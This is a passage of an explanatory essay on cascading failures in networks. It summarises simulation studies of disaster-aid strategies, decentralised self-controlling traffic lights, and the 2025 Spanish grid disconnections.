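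In *Efficient Response to Cascading Disaster Spreading*, Buzna, Peters, Helbing and colleagues (2007) studied how much help a damaged network needs and where it should go. In their simulations, a disturbance starts at one of 500 nodes and spreads along one-way or two-way links. A node fails when the disturbances reaching it exceed a threshold. Nodes recover slowly on their own and faster with aid, but each extra unit of aid helps less. The first unit cuts a node's recovery time from 4 to 2.3, the second to 1.4 and the third to 0.9. After an initial delay, aid arrives at the same rate as workers did during the August 2002 Elbe flood in Germany.

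Two of the six strategies ignore where the damage is. Under them the damage reaches the whole network whatever the delay, and full recovery requires at least this much aid:

| Network | Equal aid to every node | Aid in proportion to outgoing links |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 1,954 | 2,223 |
| Mostly local links with some shortcuts | 1,861 | 1,993 |
| Random links | 1,701 | 1,521 |
| A few large hubs | 2,203 | 1,205 |

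Favouring well-connected nodes saves 45% of the aid in a network with large hubs but wastes 14% in a grid, which has no hubs to protect.

When aid is aimed at damaged nodes, the amount needed generally grows with the delay until the damage has reached every part of the network. At intermediate delays, the same amount of aid can either stop the damage quickly or fail to stop it before it spreads everywhere, depending on where the damage began and on chance.

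The best strategy on average was to help damaged nodes first and to give more to those with more outgoing links. It was far better than dividing aid equally when aid was plentiful and prompt. When aid was scarce or late, the choice of strategy made little difference, and Buzna and colleagues conclude that even the best strategy cannot make up for a late response. In networks with random links, it was best to concentrate aid on damaged nodes if it began to arrive after a short delay, and on the nodes with the most outgoing links if the delay was long.

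In a model of networks with shortcuts, giving equal aid to all affected nodes sometimes achieved full recovery with less aid after a long delay than after a shorter one. Aid in the model stays where it first goes, so early aid piles up near where the damage began, and distant nodes run short when the damage reaches them. Real repair crews can move, so the result supports keeping some help in reserve rather than sending it late.

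Early action is often unnecessary, because most first failures don't spread. In the 14 years of North American line outages, 84% of cascades stopped at their first generation. An operator who cut off customers after every initial outage would have done so needlessly about five times in six. Early action is therefore easiest to justify where it causes little disruption, as with reconnecting a reactor or holding back new arrivals at a crowded bridge.

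### Control without a centre

All of these responses need someone who knows what is happening across the system. Helbing doubts that this is possible in a large enough system, because nobody can work out the best settings for the whole system in real time. He recommends instead giving components rules that let them coordinate with their neighbours.

His main example is traffic lights. A control centre usually sets them for the typical traffic at a given hour, but the number of cars arriving in each cycle varies widely, so many green phases are too short or too long. *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks* (2008), by Stefan Lämmer and Helbing, describes lights that respond to the traffic predicted for the next few moments. A group of cars released by one junction then tends to meet a green light at the next, without a planned "green wave".

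Local decisions alone can spread congestion. Suppose a main road has 20 cars waiting and can clear them in 40 seconds, while a side street has three cars that need 6 seconds, plus 5 seconds to change the lights. Serving the main road clears 0.5 cars a second, while switching to the side street clears 0.27. If the faster flow always got the green light, the side street would wait for as long as the main road stayed busy, and its queue could grow until it blocked another junction. Lämmer and Helbing therefore add a second rule to ensure that every approach gets a green light regularly and for long enough.

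In a simulation of central Dresden, Helbing and Lämmer compared this method with an advanced adaptive controller that they had optimised for the same streets. With this method, average travel times were shorter and varied less. *Self-organizing traffic lights* tested a related method in a simulation of a Brussels avenue and found that it halved average waiting times compared with green waves. Thunig, Kühnel and Nagel found that Lämmer and Helbing's published method could not handle realistic conditions, and had to extend it to cope with separate lanes, short periods of overload and minimum green times.

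The gains are also in everyday delays, and reducing those is not the same as stopping a cascade. Local control has an advantage in a cascade because a junction or a power plant can react without waiting for a distant control room. But the plants that disconnected in Spain in 2025 were also under local control. Each responded to its own voltage and protected its own equipment, and no second rule accounted for the effect on neighbouring plants.
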